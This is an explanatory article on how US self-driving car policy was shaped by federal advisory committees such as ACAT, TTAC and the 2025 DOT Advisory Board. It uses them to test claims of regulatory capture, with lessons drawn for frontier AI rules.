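# What autonomous vehicle advisory bodies reveal about industry shaping frontier AI rules

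## How are self-driving cars regulated in the United States, and what would count as capture?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without needing a human to watch the road. The standards body SAE International maintains a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, common in private cars, the software steers and controls speed while the human supervises. Systems count as an ADS from Level 3, where the car drives itself in limited conditions and the human has to take over outside them. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human driver within a set area. Level 4 robotaxis carry passengers in cities that include Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Nobody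 yet sells a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere.

No single US law governs self-driving cars. Since 2016, federal officials have made policy mostly through advisory committees and voluntary guidance, states have passed their own laws, and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override those state laws. Companies took part at every stage. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. Whether that happened here depends on who asked for what and why officials agreed. The same question arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the few companies that make them also know the most about them.

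### The vehicle and the driver

In the United States, the federal government usually regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate the person driving it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), sets and enforces the federal motor vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. Some also inspect vehicles. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA's 2017 guidance, listed both sets of responsibilities and proposed to leave them "largely unchanged" for automated driving.

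The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and the states have regulated drivers, but this division is hard to apply to self-driving cars. The software that decides when a robotaxi brakes is part of the vehicle, which suggests federal regulation, but it also does the job of a licensed driver, which suggests state regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* describes the division coming into question "as the roles of driver and vehicle merge", and lists this among the disagreements that have kept Congress from legislating. Some state rules written for human drivers are also obstacles for cars that steer themselves. For example, NHTSA pointed out in 2017 that certain states required a driver to keep one hand on the steering wheel at all times.

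In 2017, DOT urged states to leave the safety design and performance of ADS technology to DOT alone. This was a request, and not all states have followed it. The Congressional Research Service counted 43 states that had enacted some kind of automated-vehicle legislation by February 2026. Some of the newer rules directly concern how the software drives. The Eno Center for Transportation reported in *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* (2025) that Texas now requires permits for fully autonomous vehicles, and that California was revising its regulations to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

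States have this room because of how Congress worded the law on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Relationship to other laws*, once a federal vehicle standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. NHTSA has never issued a standard for how well an ADS must drive, so this clause does not restrict state rules on that subject. A company that wants relief from differing state rules could most obviously seek a new federal standard or a new act of Congress. The same section preserves common-law lawsuits, so a manufacturer that meets every federal standard can still be liable to someone its vehicle injures.

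### Selling first, recalling later

NHTSA does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and the agency checks and enforces afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as mirrors, brake hoses, seat belts and airbags, but do not include a driving test. *Legal Landscape*, a study from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), concluded from NHTSA's 2016 policy that no specific federal legal barrier stops a company from selling a vehicle with an automated driving system if the vehicle meets the standards and keeps a conventional design.

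NHTSA's main power over the software comes later, through investigations and recalls. The agency can open an investigation after a tip from a manufacturer, a customer or the police, and investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months. It can require a recall at the manufacturer's expense if it finds a breach of a standard, or a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even where no standard covers the defect. In 2024, Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over a software error, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis to close a federal investigation. The remedy is sometimes an over-the-air update.

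Many of the federal standards assume a human driver and the controls a driver uses, so a manufacturer that leaves out the steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. The main route, known as Part 555, allows up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles a year. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted only one exemption, which NHTSA granted in 2020 to the delivery-vehicle maker Nuro, and one petition under review, from the robotaxi company Zoox. A separate route for noncommercial imports covered 347 automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024. In July, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that a new interim rule had made exemptions more flexible, and that NHTSA was reviewing a request from Robomart, which makes a driverless, low-speed delivery vehicle.

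### Guidance and binding rules

Much of the history of self-driving policy depends on the difference between guidance and a rule. A rule is a binding requirement that an agency issues to carry out a law Congress has passed. In the usual procedure, the agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and must consider them before it issues a final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Guidance sets out what an agency hopes companies or states will do. A company that ignores guidance breaks no law, and an agency can generally issue it without the formal comment procedure.

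Federal officials have issued plenty of guidance on automated driving but hardly any rules. They published four guidance documents between 2016 and 2020. From 2018 to March 2026, NHTSA finished one rule specific to the technology, and the Congressional Research Service listed ten others in progress. The finished rule, from 2022, adapts the crashworthiness standards to vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). It covers how a vehicle protects its occupants, not how it drives. In 2020 NHTSA also asked for comments on a possible framework for defining and assessing the safety of ADS performance, and more than five years later it was still analysing them. Work on a national performance standard has now begun. Holland & Knight describe a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to develop it, so outside technical bodies will help shape the binding rules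 too.

The one important exception to the voluntary pattern is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. The order is binding, although NHTSA issued it without a rulemaking.

The choice between guidance and rules also affects how much evidence of industry influence is available. Guidance may leave much less than a rulemaking, which produces a proposal, a file of comments and a final text that a reader can compare.

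### How a federal advisory committee works

Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has governed how federal agencies get advice from standing groups of outside advisers. The law requires a charter, balanced membership and, as a rule, open meetings and public records. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ACAT Charter* created the Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation (ACAT) in December 2016, with no more than 25 voting members, a budget of about $200,000 a year plus staff, and a plan to meet roughly twice a year.

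Committee members serve either as representatives or as special government employees, and the difference matters for arguments about capture. A representative speaks for a company, union, city or other interest. A special government employee is chosen for personal expertise and must follow federal ethics rules. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Committee Management Policy and Procedures* (2026), those rules involve an annual financial disclosure report, ethics training, and an expectation that the member will deliberate free from conflicts of interest. A registered lobbyist may serve only as a representative.

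An executive who sits as a representative and argues for the company's position is doing what the role calls for. The safeguard is to have other members with different interests. The ACAT charter is vague about this balance. It commits the Secretary of Transportation to seek a membership "fairly balanced in terms of points of view" but sets no quota for companies, unions or safety groups.

The rules on openness are more exact. Officials had to announce each ACAT meeting at least 15 days ahead, admit the public unless a specific legal exception applied, and keep minutes listing everyone present and the committee's conclusions. They also had to make reports and other records available for public inspection. Subcommittees had to bring their advice to the full committee before it could go to the department.

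An advisory committee has no power over policy. A federal official calls the meetings, approves the agenda and can adjourn a session. The Secretary chooses the members, can remove them at any time, and may reject a recommendation or withdraw a task while the committee is still working on it. ACAT's charter would lapse after two years unless the Secretary renewed it. A committee packed with company executives could therefore achieve nothing, while a company without a seat might get the policy it wants through comment letters, private meetings or Congress. Counting seats is a reasonable place to begin, but it cannot settle whether capture occurred.

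### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that as a rule an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry might want four things from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hobble substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. (The phrase "regulatory capture" came from elsewhere. Stigler never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.)

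One of Stigler's own cases concerns the limits that states put on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Comparing states, Stigler found that weight limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. The pattern fits the interests involved, but it is weaker evidence of how any particular legislature reached its decision.

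Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have drawn this sort of inference far too readily. In their example, an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Writers have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

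Carpenter and Moss's own definition is much stricter. Regulation is captured when it repeatedly serves the industry it governs at the public's expense, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation is "deeply insufficient". They say anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that this standard may miss some real cases, but they think people far more often see capture where there is none.

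Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less valuable, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Their idea of "corrosive capture" matters more for self-driving cars. The industries Stigler described mostly wanted regulation, to keep competitors out, whereas in corrosive capture firms get regulation weakened, so that it is less strict or less costly than would best serve the public. Preemption can weaken regulation in this way, and they cite federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. But they consider deregulation that elected legislators enact less likely to meet their definition than deregulation that an agency starts by itself.

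An industry can gain influence over an agency by supplying information, without the usual pressure. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes rulemakings in which participants overwhelm an agency with letters, technical comments, meetings and petitions, all of which it must legally consider. Groups with less money cannot keep up with the volume, so they drop out, and the agency increasingly hears from one side. Wagner calls this information capture, and holds that it can occur even when officials are determined to resist and when nobody is trying to manipulate the process.

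Wagner differs on that last point from Carpenter and Moss, who hold that capture requires intent. Wagner's account also starts from environmental rulemaking, where regulators have too much information. With a new technology, they may have too little, because the companies hold most of it. In a broader sense, information capture is influence that an industry gains because regulators depend on the volume or complexity of the information it supplies. It is best treated as one way in which industry influences regulators, and calling a given case "capture" requires separate evidence.

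### A test in four questions

These definitions boil down to a test that can be put to a committee report, a guidance document, a state law or a bill:

1. What did industry ask for?
2. Did policy move that way?
3. Did industry's action cause the move?
4. Was the public worse off?

The first two can usually be answered from public documents, if the requests came before the decision. Causation is much harder to establish. Officials may have already planned the change, other groups may have wanted the same thing, or a new administration may have shared the companies' views. Good evidence would be a draft that changed after a company objected, or wording in the final text that came from a company's proposal.

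The fourth question needs some standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests asking whether policy has departed, in the industry's favour, from the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. For vehicle safety law, that intent is to reduce deaths and injuries, but it is hard to tell which rules would do so. An estimated 39,345 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024, and either a lax rule or one that delays automated vehicles could increase deaths, depending on whether the vehicles drive more safely than people. Waymo's review of its first 7 million or so driverless miles, published in 2023, found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than a human benchmark. But the Congressional Research Service reports no consensus on how to evaluate such vehicles, and notes that they run only in limited areas and that software updates can make older results a poor guide, so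 the answer to the fourth question will often be "unknown".

An invented example shows why all four are needed. Suppose that Tarn, a company that builds driverless delivery carts, asks NHTSA to let driverless vehicles omit their mirrors, and a year later NHTSA issues a rule that allows it. Tarn got what it wanted, but that alone does not show capture. If the agency's engineers had drafted the rule before Tarn asked, after their own tests showed that the carts' cameras saw everything a mirror would show, then Tarn did not cause the rule and nobody is worse off. If Tarn had supplied those tests and the engineers had checked them, the company would have influenced the rule through accurate evidence. But suppose the tests showed that the cameras missed cyclists, the engineers wanted to keep the mirror requirement until Tarn fixed the fault, and Tarn's lobbyists persuaded the head of the agency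 to overrule them. That would be a strong case for capture, even though Tarn's request and the wording of the final rule would be the same as in the other cases.

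## Who sat on the federal advisory committees, and what advice came out?

Since the end of 2016, DOT has set up three advisory bodies that advised on self-driving vehicles or could have. The automation committee, ACAT, met once, in January 2017. The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC) met four times in 2024 and adopted a 99-page report. The DOT Advisory Board, which began work in 2025, covers transport infrastructure in general. All three fall under FACA, so the public can see who served and read at least some of the minutes.

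The table sorts members by their main job at the time. Founders, investors and law-firm partners count as company members.

| Where members worked | ACAT, January 2017 | TTAC, December 2024 | DOT Advisory Board, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Universities and research institutes | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Government | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Unions | 1 | 2 | 0 |
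| Safety, consumer, disability and privacy groups | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 30 | 12 |

Companies and trade associations held 15 of ACAT's 24 seats, 10 of TTAC's 30, and 9 of the Advisory Board's 12. A few members could be classified differently. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, ran his own consulting firm, but he is listed under "other" because his comments to ACAT were about aviation safety. Counting him as a company member would raise ACAT's industry total to 16. Two TTAC members, from EV Noire and Incite, worked for organisations that are harder to classify. The National Safety Council is counted as a safety group, but it has 13,000 member companies.

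Three bodies are too few to show how much membership affects advice. They served different secretaries and worked on different questions, and only TTAC finished a report on automated driving, so there is no report from an industry-heavy committee to compare with it. The records can show what company members asked for, what other members gained through negotiation, and how much depended on the department that had invited them.

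### What ACAT's members asked for

ACAT met only once, on January 16, 2017, four days before Donald Trump took office. Mary Barra, chief executive of General Motors, and Eric Garcetti, mayor of Los Angeles, co-chaired the meeting, and Anthony Foxx, the outgoing transportation secretary, addressed it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation Record of Meeting* (2017), the meeting lasted less than three hours, and members spent much of that time introducing themselves and explaining what they hoped the committee would do. Those remarks are the closest ACAT came to giving advice.

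The 13 company members had different stakes in the subject. General Motors, Waymo, Zoox, Uber and the parts supplier Delphi were working on self-driving vehicles. FedEx might buy them, and the insurer State Farm would have to pay for some of their crashes. Zipline had no cars; it delivered blood by drone in Rwanda.

Several of them did agree that they did not want a different set of rules in every state. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, asked the committee to advance a "flexible, national, voluntary framework" for testing and deployment, and to address the regulatory barriers that NHTSA had identified. Gerry Murphy, an aviation lawyer at Amazon, wanted "uniform federal rules" in place of a "patchwork quilt". John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, also hoped for a national framework. Dean Garfield, who ran a technology trade association, came closest to defending state rules when he asked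 how states could experiment without producing a "hodgepodge".

Krafcik's request and Murphy's differ more than they first appear to, because uniform federal rules could be strict, while a voluntary framework binds nobody. If Congress adopted a voluntary framework and also stopped states from writing their own rules, a company could ignore the framework and be subject only to traffic law, lawsuits and NHTSA's recall power. The minutes don't show Krafcik asking Congress to block state rules, but this scenario shows why a framework that is both national and voluntary could limit regulation more than either feature would alone.

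Like the companies, Garcetti, the mayor of a large city, complained of a "patchwork." He welcomed the prospect of national standards and thought government should have a light touch in the early days of automation. His agreement with the companies makes it harder to argue that the idea was simply industry's.

Krafcik's phrase about a flexible, national, voluntary framework did, however, reappear almost word for word in the summary of major themes at the end of the minutes. It is listed there as something that a number of unnamed members would like to see, but in the individual remarks only Krafcik used it. This is a small example of how a committee can adopt one company's language, although whoever drafted the summary may just have found the phrase a handy way to describe what several people wanted.

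Some company members had narrower requests. The 2016 federal guidance asked developers for a safety assessment covering 15 areas. Mary Gustanski, Delphi's head of engineering, found this very broad and very deep, and suggested that ACAT work out what it should mean. Later in the meeting she volunteered to work on safe deployment with Tim Kentley-Klay, the chief executive of Zoox, and to add context on the assessments. Delphi and Zoox would then have been the first to interpret a document that regulators wanted from companies like theirs, though they were also among those best placed to know which parts made engineering sense. Keller Rinaudo, the head of Zipline, wanted room for small experiments without regulatory barriers, and hoped the group would focus less on incremental safety improvements and more on the big benefits of automation.

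The members from outside industry had other priorities. Ed Wytkind, who led the transport arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, warned that automation might put millions of people out of work, and wanted the committee to examine the safety of automated vehicles carrying hazardous cargo. Debbie Hersman of the National Safety Council thought saving lives should come first. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who studies how people work with automated systems, thought the main issue was how to test technology that contains artificial intelligence, which she said all companies struggled with. Henry Claypool, a disability policy expert, wanted designers to consider wheelchair users and blind passengers from the start. Sullenberger could not attend, but he argued in his comments that a system should either keep its human operator meaningfully engaged throughout or never need one to intervene.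 His argument is a real objection to Level 3 cars, which don't meet either condition.

Some industry members shared these concerns. Lisa Jackson of Apple, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, spoke about jobs, privacy, accessibility and the risk that automation would increase travel. Robin Chase, co-founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar, worried about workers and about cities losing income from parking and fuel taxes. Chris Spear, head of the American Trucking Associations, agreed with the union that driverless trucks full of hazardous cargo would be unnerving. Going by the minutes, even the members most worried about safety did not ask that companies get federal approval before selling the vehicles.

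The open discussion was franker, though the minutes do not name the speakers. One member said that policymakers "should not lead with regulation". Another, with long experience of Washington, said that the least successful committees were the ones that avoided difficult issues such as job loss. Garcetti wanted a blueprint with two-year and five-year targets. The federal official in charge explained that DOT would have to respond to any written recommendation, but ACAT never wrote one.

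### One meeting, then two years of silence

DOT did not convene ACAT again. In August 2017, Transport Topics' *Autonomous Transportation Committee Stalls Under Trump* quoted Cummings, who called the January session a "meet and greet". She was puzzled, having expected the new president to love the committee "because it's heavy on industry". Zimmer had already resigned, and Waymo believed the group was inactive.

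Two years later, The Verge reported that DOT had terminated ACAT earlier in 2019 without telling several of its members, including Sullenberger, Jackson and the vice chair, the Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes. (The Verge counted 25 members, one more than the minutes, because it included Robert Reich, a Berkeley public policy professor who said DOT had never contacted him.) DOT's official justification was that it was already consulting widely as part of AV 3.0, its 2018 guidance on automated vehicles, and could gather views "outside of the committee". A spokesperson added that such committees can cost about $200,000 a year. ACAT had cost $41,244 in all, including $1,244 for travel, but it had met only once.

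The members disagreed about whether the termination mattered. Cummings called it "egregious" and said the committee had been "pro industry" if anything. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, valued committees for allowing candour and collaboration within a transparent structure. Claypool was less bothered. He had always seen the committee as just a platform, expected progress to depend on the companies, and did not mind that DOT was dealing with them more directly.

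ACAT is almost useless as evidence of capture. Companies had most of the seats and some asked for voluntary national policy, but the committee gave no advice, so it cannot have caused what DOT did next. The new administration inherited a friendly panel that it could have asked to endorse a hands-off approach, but it chose to ignore the panel.

ACAT's closure may have mattered more to the minority, because Waymo and General Motors could still reach DOT officials without it. Wytkind, Hersman and Cummings lost a public meeting where chief executives had to listen to them. DOT told The Verge that it would rely on public notices and comments, a process open to anyone, but Wagner's account of information capture suggests that such a process favours whoever has the resources to send the most material. ACAT's records cannot show whether that happened here, so the evidence would have to come from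 the guidance documents.

### TTAC gave industry a third of the seats

Pete Buttigieg, President Biden's transportation secretary, launched the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC) with 27 members at the end of 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Launches New Advisory Committee to Help Shape Federal Approach* (2023). It had 30 members by the time of its final report (Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, 2024). The three additional members came from the transit technology company Via, Infrastructure Ventures and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, raising industry's share from 7 of 27 seats to 10 of 30. Only two members, from Waymo and the self-driving truck company Aurora, worked for firms whose main business was automated driving. Members who could balance their influence included a Teamsters official, the head of San Francisco's transport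 agency, and a fire chief from Chandler, Arizona.

Seven members served as special government employees rather than representatives, and all seven worked at universities or research institutes. ACAT had also included special government employees, since the official running its meeting reminded them to complete their ethics training, but its minutes do not identify them.

Industry had an even smaller share of the subcommittee that did most of the work on automated driving. Three of its 16 participants came from companies or trade associations: Nat Beuse of Aurora, David Quinalty of Waymo, and Laura Chace of ITS America, a transport technology association. A deputy director of the California Department of Motor Vehicles chaired the group. The fire chief led the work on first responders, the Teamsters official led on the workforce, and Steven Shladover, a research engineer at Berkeley, led on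 data. Quinalty, Waymo's head of federal policy, helped with the data work, although his boss, Tekedra Mawakana, held the seat on the full committee.

DOT's instructions limited what the committee could say. DOT asked how it could help state and local governments as vehicles moved from testing to regular service, what data agencies and companies should share, and how to prepare workers. The committee found the list too long for a year's work and concentrated on data, first responders and jobs. DOT had not asked whether federal law should displace state law, or whether NHTSA should set a standard for how well an automated system drives. Members would have been most likely to split on those questions, so their agreement in the final report is less surprising.

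### The advice on driving data

The committee started from the view that nobody could yet say how safe automated driving was across the industry. Some deployments appeared to be doing well, but members thought they could not generalise from any one of them. The vehicles had driven a minuscule fraction of the miles that usually support federal safety decisions, and only in a few places and conditions. Data on human drivers was also of little use for comparison, because the mileage figures combine very different roads and vehicles. New robotaxis on city streets need to be compared with new human-driven cars on similar streets, and agencies did not publish data broken down that way.

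TTAC made 13 recommendations on data. It wanted DOT to collect figures on human driving by county, type of road and type of vehicle. It also wanted independent research into effects beyond crashes, such as whether people would switch from buses to robotaxis. Panels of local agencies, unions, researchers, consumers and companies would advise on the methods. The committee recommended training for state regulators, and help for local agencies in working out whether findings from elsewhere applied to them. It also asked NHTSA to publish the results of its crash investigations much faster, because the technology was changing so quickly that late findings might be of little use.

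The most specific advice concerned the Standing General Order, NHTSA's crash-reporting mandate. TTAC recommended that NHTSA keep the order, seek public comments on how to update it, and distinguish more clearly between automated driving and driver assistance. It also wanted NHTSA to publish regular analyses of the reports and review which details it withholds from the public.

The biggest gap was mileage. Companies had to report certain crashes but not how far their vehicles had driven, and without that figure nobody can calculate a crash rate. Suppose two companies each report ten crashes, one after a million miles and the other after ten million. The first company's vehicles crash ten times as often per mile, but the two companies would look equal from the crash reports alone.

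The committee worded its advice cautiously on the most contested points. It asked NHTSA to "evaluate" its redactions and find out whether the public would benefit from fewer of them, but did not ask for fewer. Under the committee's principles for all future data collection, data should be detailed enough for outsiders to verify a safety analysis, but collection should protect trade secrets and burden companies and agencies as little as possible. These aims will sometimes conflict, and the committee did not say which should take priority, so a company that wanted to withhold data and a researcher who wanted to see it could both cite the principles.

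The sections by the fire chief and the Teamsters official were more pointed. First responders had reported driverless vehicles that blocked fire engines, drove over hoses and intruded on emergency scenes, and DOT collected no data on most of these incidents. The committee still noted that most encounters had gone smoothly, and credited cooperation between companies and local responders. It recommended a plan covering research, industry standards and possibly regulation. On jobs, it wanted applicants for relevant federal grants to submit workforce data. It also suggested that DOT study whether companies were sending related jobs overseas or having employees train the systems meant to replace them, a study that an industry-run committee would have been unlikely to propose.

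### Bargaining in the signed comments

TTAC let each member attach a signed comment of up to 200 words to every chapter, and these comments are a rare record of what individual members wanted. Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, was proud of the automated driving chapter. She picked out its call for valid comparisons between automated and conventional driving, the principle that data requests should be "clear and defensible", the protections for confidential material, the plan for first responders, and the suggestion that NHTSA consider collecting mileage data.

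Waymo had already published comparisons of its own crash record per mile, so a general requirement to report mileage would probably add little to its work and could embarrass competitors with worse records. Researchers wanted the mileage too, so Waymo's interest and the public's seem to have matched in this case.

Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan and one of the special government employees, wanted to go further and make reporting mandatory. Voluntary data collection "may seem like an industry-friendly compromise", she wrote, but it leads to poor analysis. She argued that mandatory reporting treats companies equally, rewards good ones by allowing accurate comparison, and need not be a heavy burden if regulators choose the data carefully. The committee had backed mandatory crash reporting by supporting the Standing General Order, but it left open whether companies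 would have to supply any of the much wider range of data it wanted on congestion, energy use and access for disabled people.

Members also used their comments to try to shape how DOT would read the report. The committee had written that experts lacked a consensus on how to assess automated driving. Mawakana pointed DOT to a new set of best practices from safety researchers, insurance experts and developers, which she and Waymo thought went a long way toward such a consensus. This may well be useful expertise, but Waymo was recommending how to assess its own product, and DOT would need its own specialists to judge whether those practices were good ones. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was much more critical of the industry. He complained of "overhype, false premises, mishaps, a lack of transparency", and thought the results had placed unacceptable burdens on states,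 local communities and first responders.

Members disagreed more over the chapter on artificial intelligence. Mawakana declined to support the whole chapter, partly because the committee described some sections as incomplete. She also objected to prejudging the AI in automated vehicles as higher risk, "especially when automated driving is robustly regulated by USDOT". That overstated the regulation, since NHTSA had no driving standard and the chapter she had just praised reported no national consensus on minimum performance.

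The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record more of the bargaining, from the final session on December 13. Kelly Funkhouser of Consumer Reports wanted to remove the word "safety" from a phrase about the benefits of driver assistance. John Bozzella, who led the carmakers' trade association, objected that this would imply there was no safety benefit, and they settled on "safety and convenience benefits". Funkhouser also got the committee to replace a phrase about entrusting AI with decisions, arguing that the technology had not yet earned trust. Company members were not always trying to weaken the text, since Quinalty, sitting in for Mawakana, asked to restore the original wording of a passage on data analysis that a late edit had narrowed.

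The largest change to the AI chapter was a new emphasis on economic competitiveness, which the subcommittee added after comments on an earlier draft. Bozzella warned that the United States could lose its edge by being too cautious. An academic planner and a San Francisco transport official also welcomed the change, which is a reason not to attribute it to Bozzella alone. Everyone present voted for the AI chapter except Beuse, who abstained. Nobody objected to the automated driving chapter.

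The two industry members were also wary of publicity. Bozzella thought DOT should decide how to publicise the work, and Beuse said that a vote to approve the recommendations did not mean they were ready for a wide audience. But Shladover and others wanted slides and a media kit. The committee had livestreamed the meeting, so its discussion was already public.

TTAC is the best evidence here that companies can take part in a committee without controlling it. Waymo got several things it wanted and accepted others that it might not have chosen. But such a committee can agree only on what all its members will accept. Mawakana made a similar point when she described the chapter as the area where their "diverse perspectives are in alignment". A company can therefore help keep out a stronger recommendation even if it cannot write the final one. Without drafts from the subcommittee, we cannot tell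 how often that happened.

### What became of the report

TTAC presented its work to Deputy Secretary Polly Trottenberg on the day of the vote. She warned that DOT might be entering a period of fiscal constraint, which could limit what it carried out. The second Trump administration took office less than six weeks later.

The U.S. Department of Transportation posted the report online, but in April 2025 its *Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee* page showed no response to the recommendations. It is unclear whether the department ever replied or whether the committee influenced any later policy. A change to crash reporting that resembled the committee's advice would not prove influence, because NHTSA already knew about problems such as missing mileage.

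It is also unclear whether TTAC still exists. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Charter of the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee* (2024) describes it as a discretionary committee, so no act of Congress required a later secretary to keep it. The Federal Register's *Notice To Renew the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC)* (2024) extended the charter for two years from July 25, 2024, so without another renewal it would have expired in July 2026. By then the original members' two-year terms had also ended, and DOT had dismissed advisory committee members across the department.

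Although their memberships differed, ACAT and TTAC both held their last known meetings in the final weeks of an administration, and the officials who inherited them had no obligation to follow up. That timing could easily affect what happens to a committee's advice more than its membership does.

### The 2025 DOT Advisory Board

Secretary Sean Duffy started again with a smaller group, which DOT described in a May 2025 Federal Register notice, *U.S. Department of Transportation Advisory Board*. The Board would have about ten members and meet quarterly. It would recommend ways to modernise infrastructure, identify investments in technology, suggest regulatory changes that reduce "bureaucratic obstacles", and advise on public-private partnerships.

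The notice said membership would be balanced, as FACA requires, among aviation, logistics, infrastructure, construction, finance and law. It did not list unions, safety groups, passengers or state governments. On this reading, a committee can be balanced if its members come from enough different industries. By contrast, Foxx had appointed a union leader and two mayors to ACAT.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Appoints Members* (2025) names the 12 people Duffy appointed to the Board in July. They included the heads of a parking company, a bus operator and a rail business, an infrastructure investor at Macquarie, and an airline captain, but nobody from a self-driving company. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees* later described all the members as representing the private sector, though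 Trent Morse was a White House personnel official when he was appointed and had moved to a law firm by December.

The first meeting lasted an hour. *Agenda* (McCoshen, 2025), an email to members from DOT's White House liaison, listed questions Duffy might ask them: which technologies the country was underinvesting in, which regulatory improvement would reduce unnecessary obstacles, and where public-private partnerships had the greatest potential. None of the questions was about safety. At the meeting, Duffy said he wanted more American private capital in American infrastructure (FreightWaves, *Duffy urges more American dollars invested in US infrastructure*).

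By December the Board had a set of preliminary proposals, according to the *United States Department of Transportation (DOT) Advisory Board Meeting Summary* (2025). Members often led on subjects close to their own business. The Macquarie investor promoted a federal office for public-private partnerships and incentives for states to lease public assets to private operators. The parking executive proposed a national expansion of truck parking, and the rail executive proposed modernising freight rail. The summary does not mention automated driving.

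This looks more like capture than anything in ACAT or TTAC, but DOT had written public-private partnerships into the Board's remit before the Board had any members, and Duffy asked for ideas on them at the first meeting. The members may have been telling him what he already wanted to hear. When a secretary picks advisers for their views, the advice suits both sides, and the advice alone doesn't show who influenced whom. The Board would meet Carpenter and Moss's test only if industry had shaped the remit or changed Duffy's mind about something.

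The Board's work has also been harder to observe than TTAC's. DOT cancelled a public meeting scheduled for October 22, 2025, according to PRIA's *DOT Advisory Board Sets Public Meeting on Policy Matters* (2025). The Eno Center found recordings of two public meetings and noted that members at the December meeting referred to others that were not public. At that meeting, someone told Duffy that they would "keep everything very high level" because the stream was public. FACA allows some private meetings, so holding them may not have broken any rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice of public meeting* scheduled another public session for March 18, 2026. The chair had promised comprehensive recommendations for the meeting after December's, but it is unclear what became of them.

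### Dismissals and closed doors

In August 2025, a month after the Board's first meeting, DOT dismissed the members of dozens of its other advisory committees, according to *Aviation and rail safety advisers dismissed over DEI and climate concerns* (Pawlyk and Acharya, 2025). A spokesperson told NOTUS that many of the committees had not met in over a year, that others had produced no recommendations, and that some were "overrun" with people devoted to diversity and climate causes. DOT said it would not permanently disband any committee and invited new nominations within 30 days. All 12 of the Advisory Board's original members were still serving in December.

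ACAT's history gives some support to the complaint about idle committees, but the complaint fits the Railroad Safety Advisory Committee less well. In the letter dismissing that committee's members, the acting head of the Federal Railroad Administration thanked them for work that had "informed policy" and had likely made railways safer. The AFL-CIO's transport unions demanded their seats back so that frontline workers would not be excluded.

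The Eno Center found in early 2026 that DOT had asked for nominations to several committees in September 2025 but had not announced new members for any of them. DOT had also terminated seven committees during 2025, despite its assurance in August. TTAC was not among the committees the Eno Center named.

The trend toward closed meetings is older, and both parties share it. Before 2019, DOT's advisory committees had never held more than two closed meetings in a year. They closed 21 percent of their meetings in 2019 and 59 percent in 2021, under President Biden. These figures cover every DOT committee, most of which have nothing to do with self-driving cars, and a committee may have good reasons to close a session. But Krafcik's phrase can be traced from his remarks to the summary of what members wanted only because ACAT met in public and kept detailed minutes.

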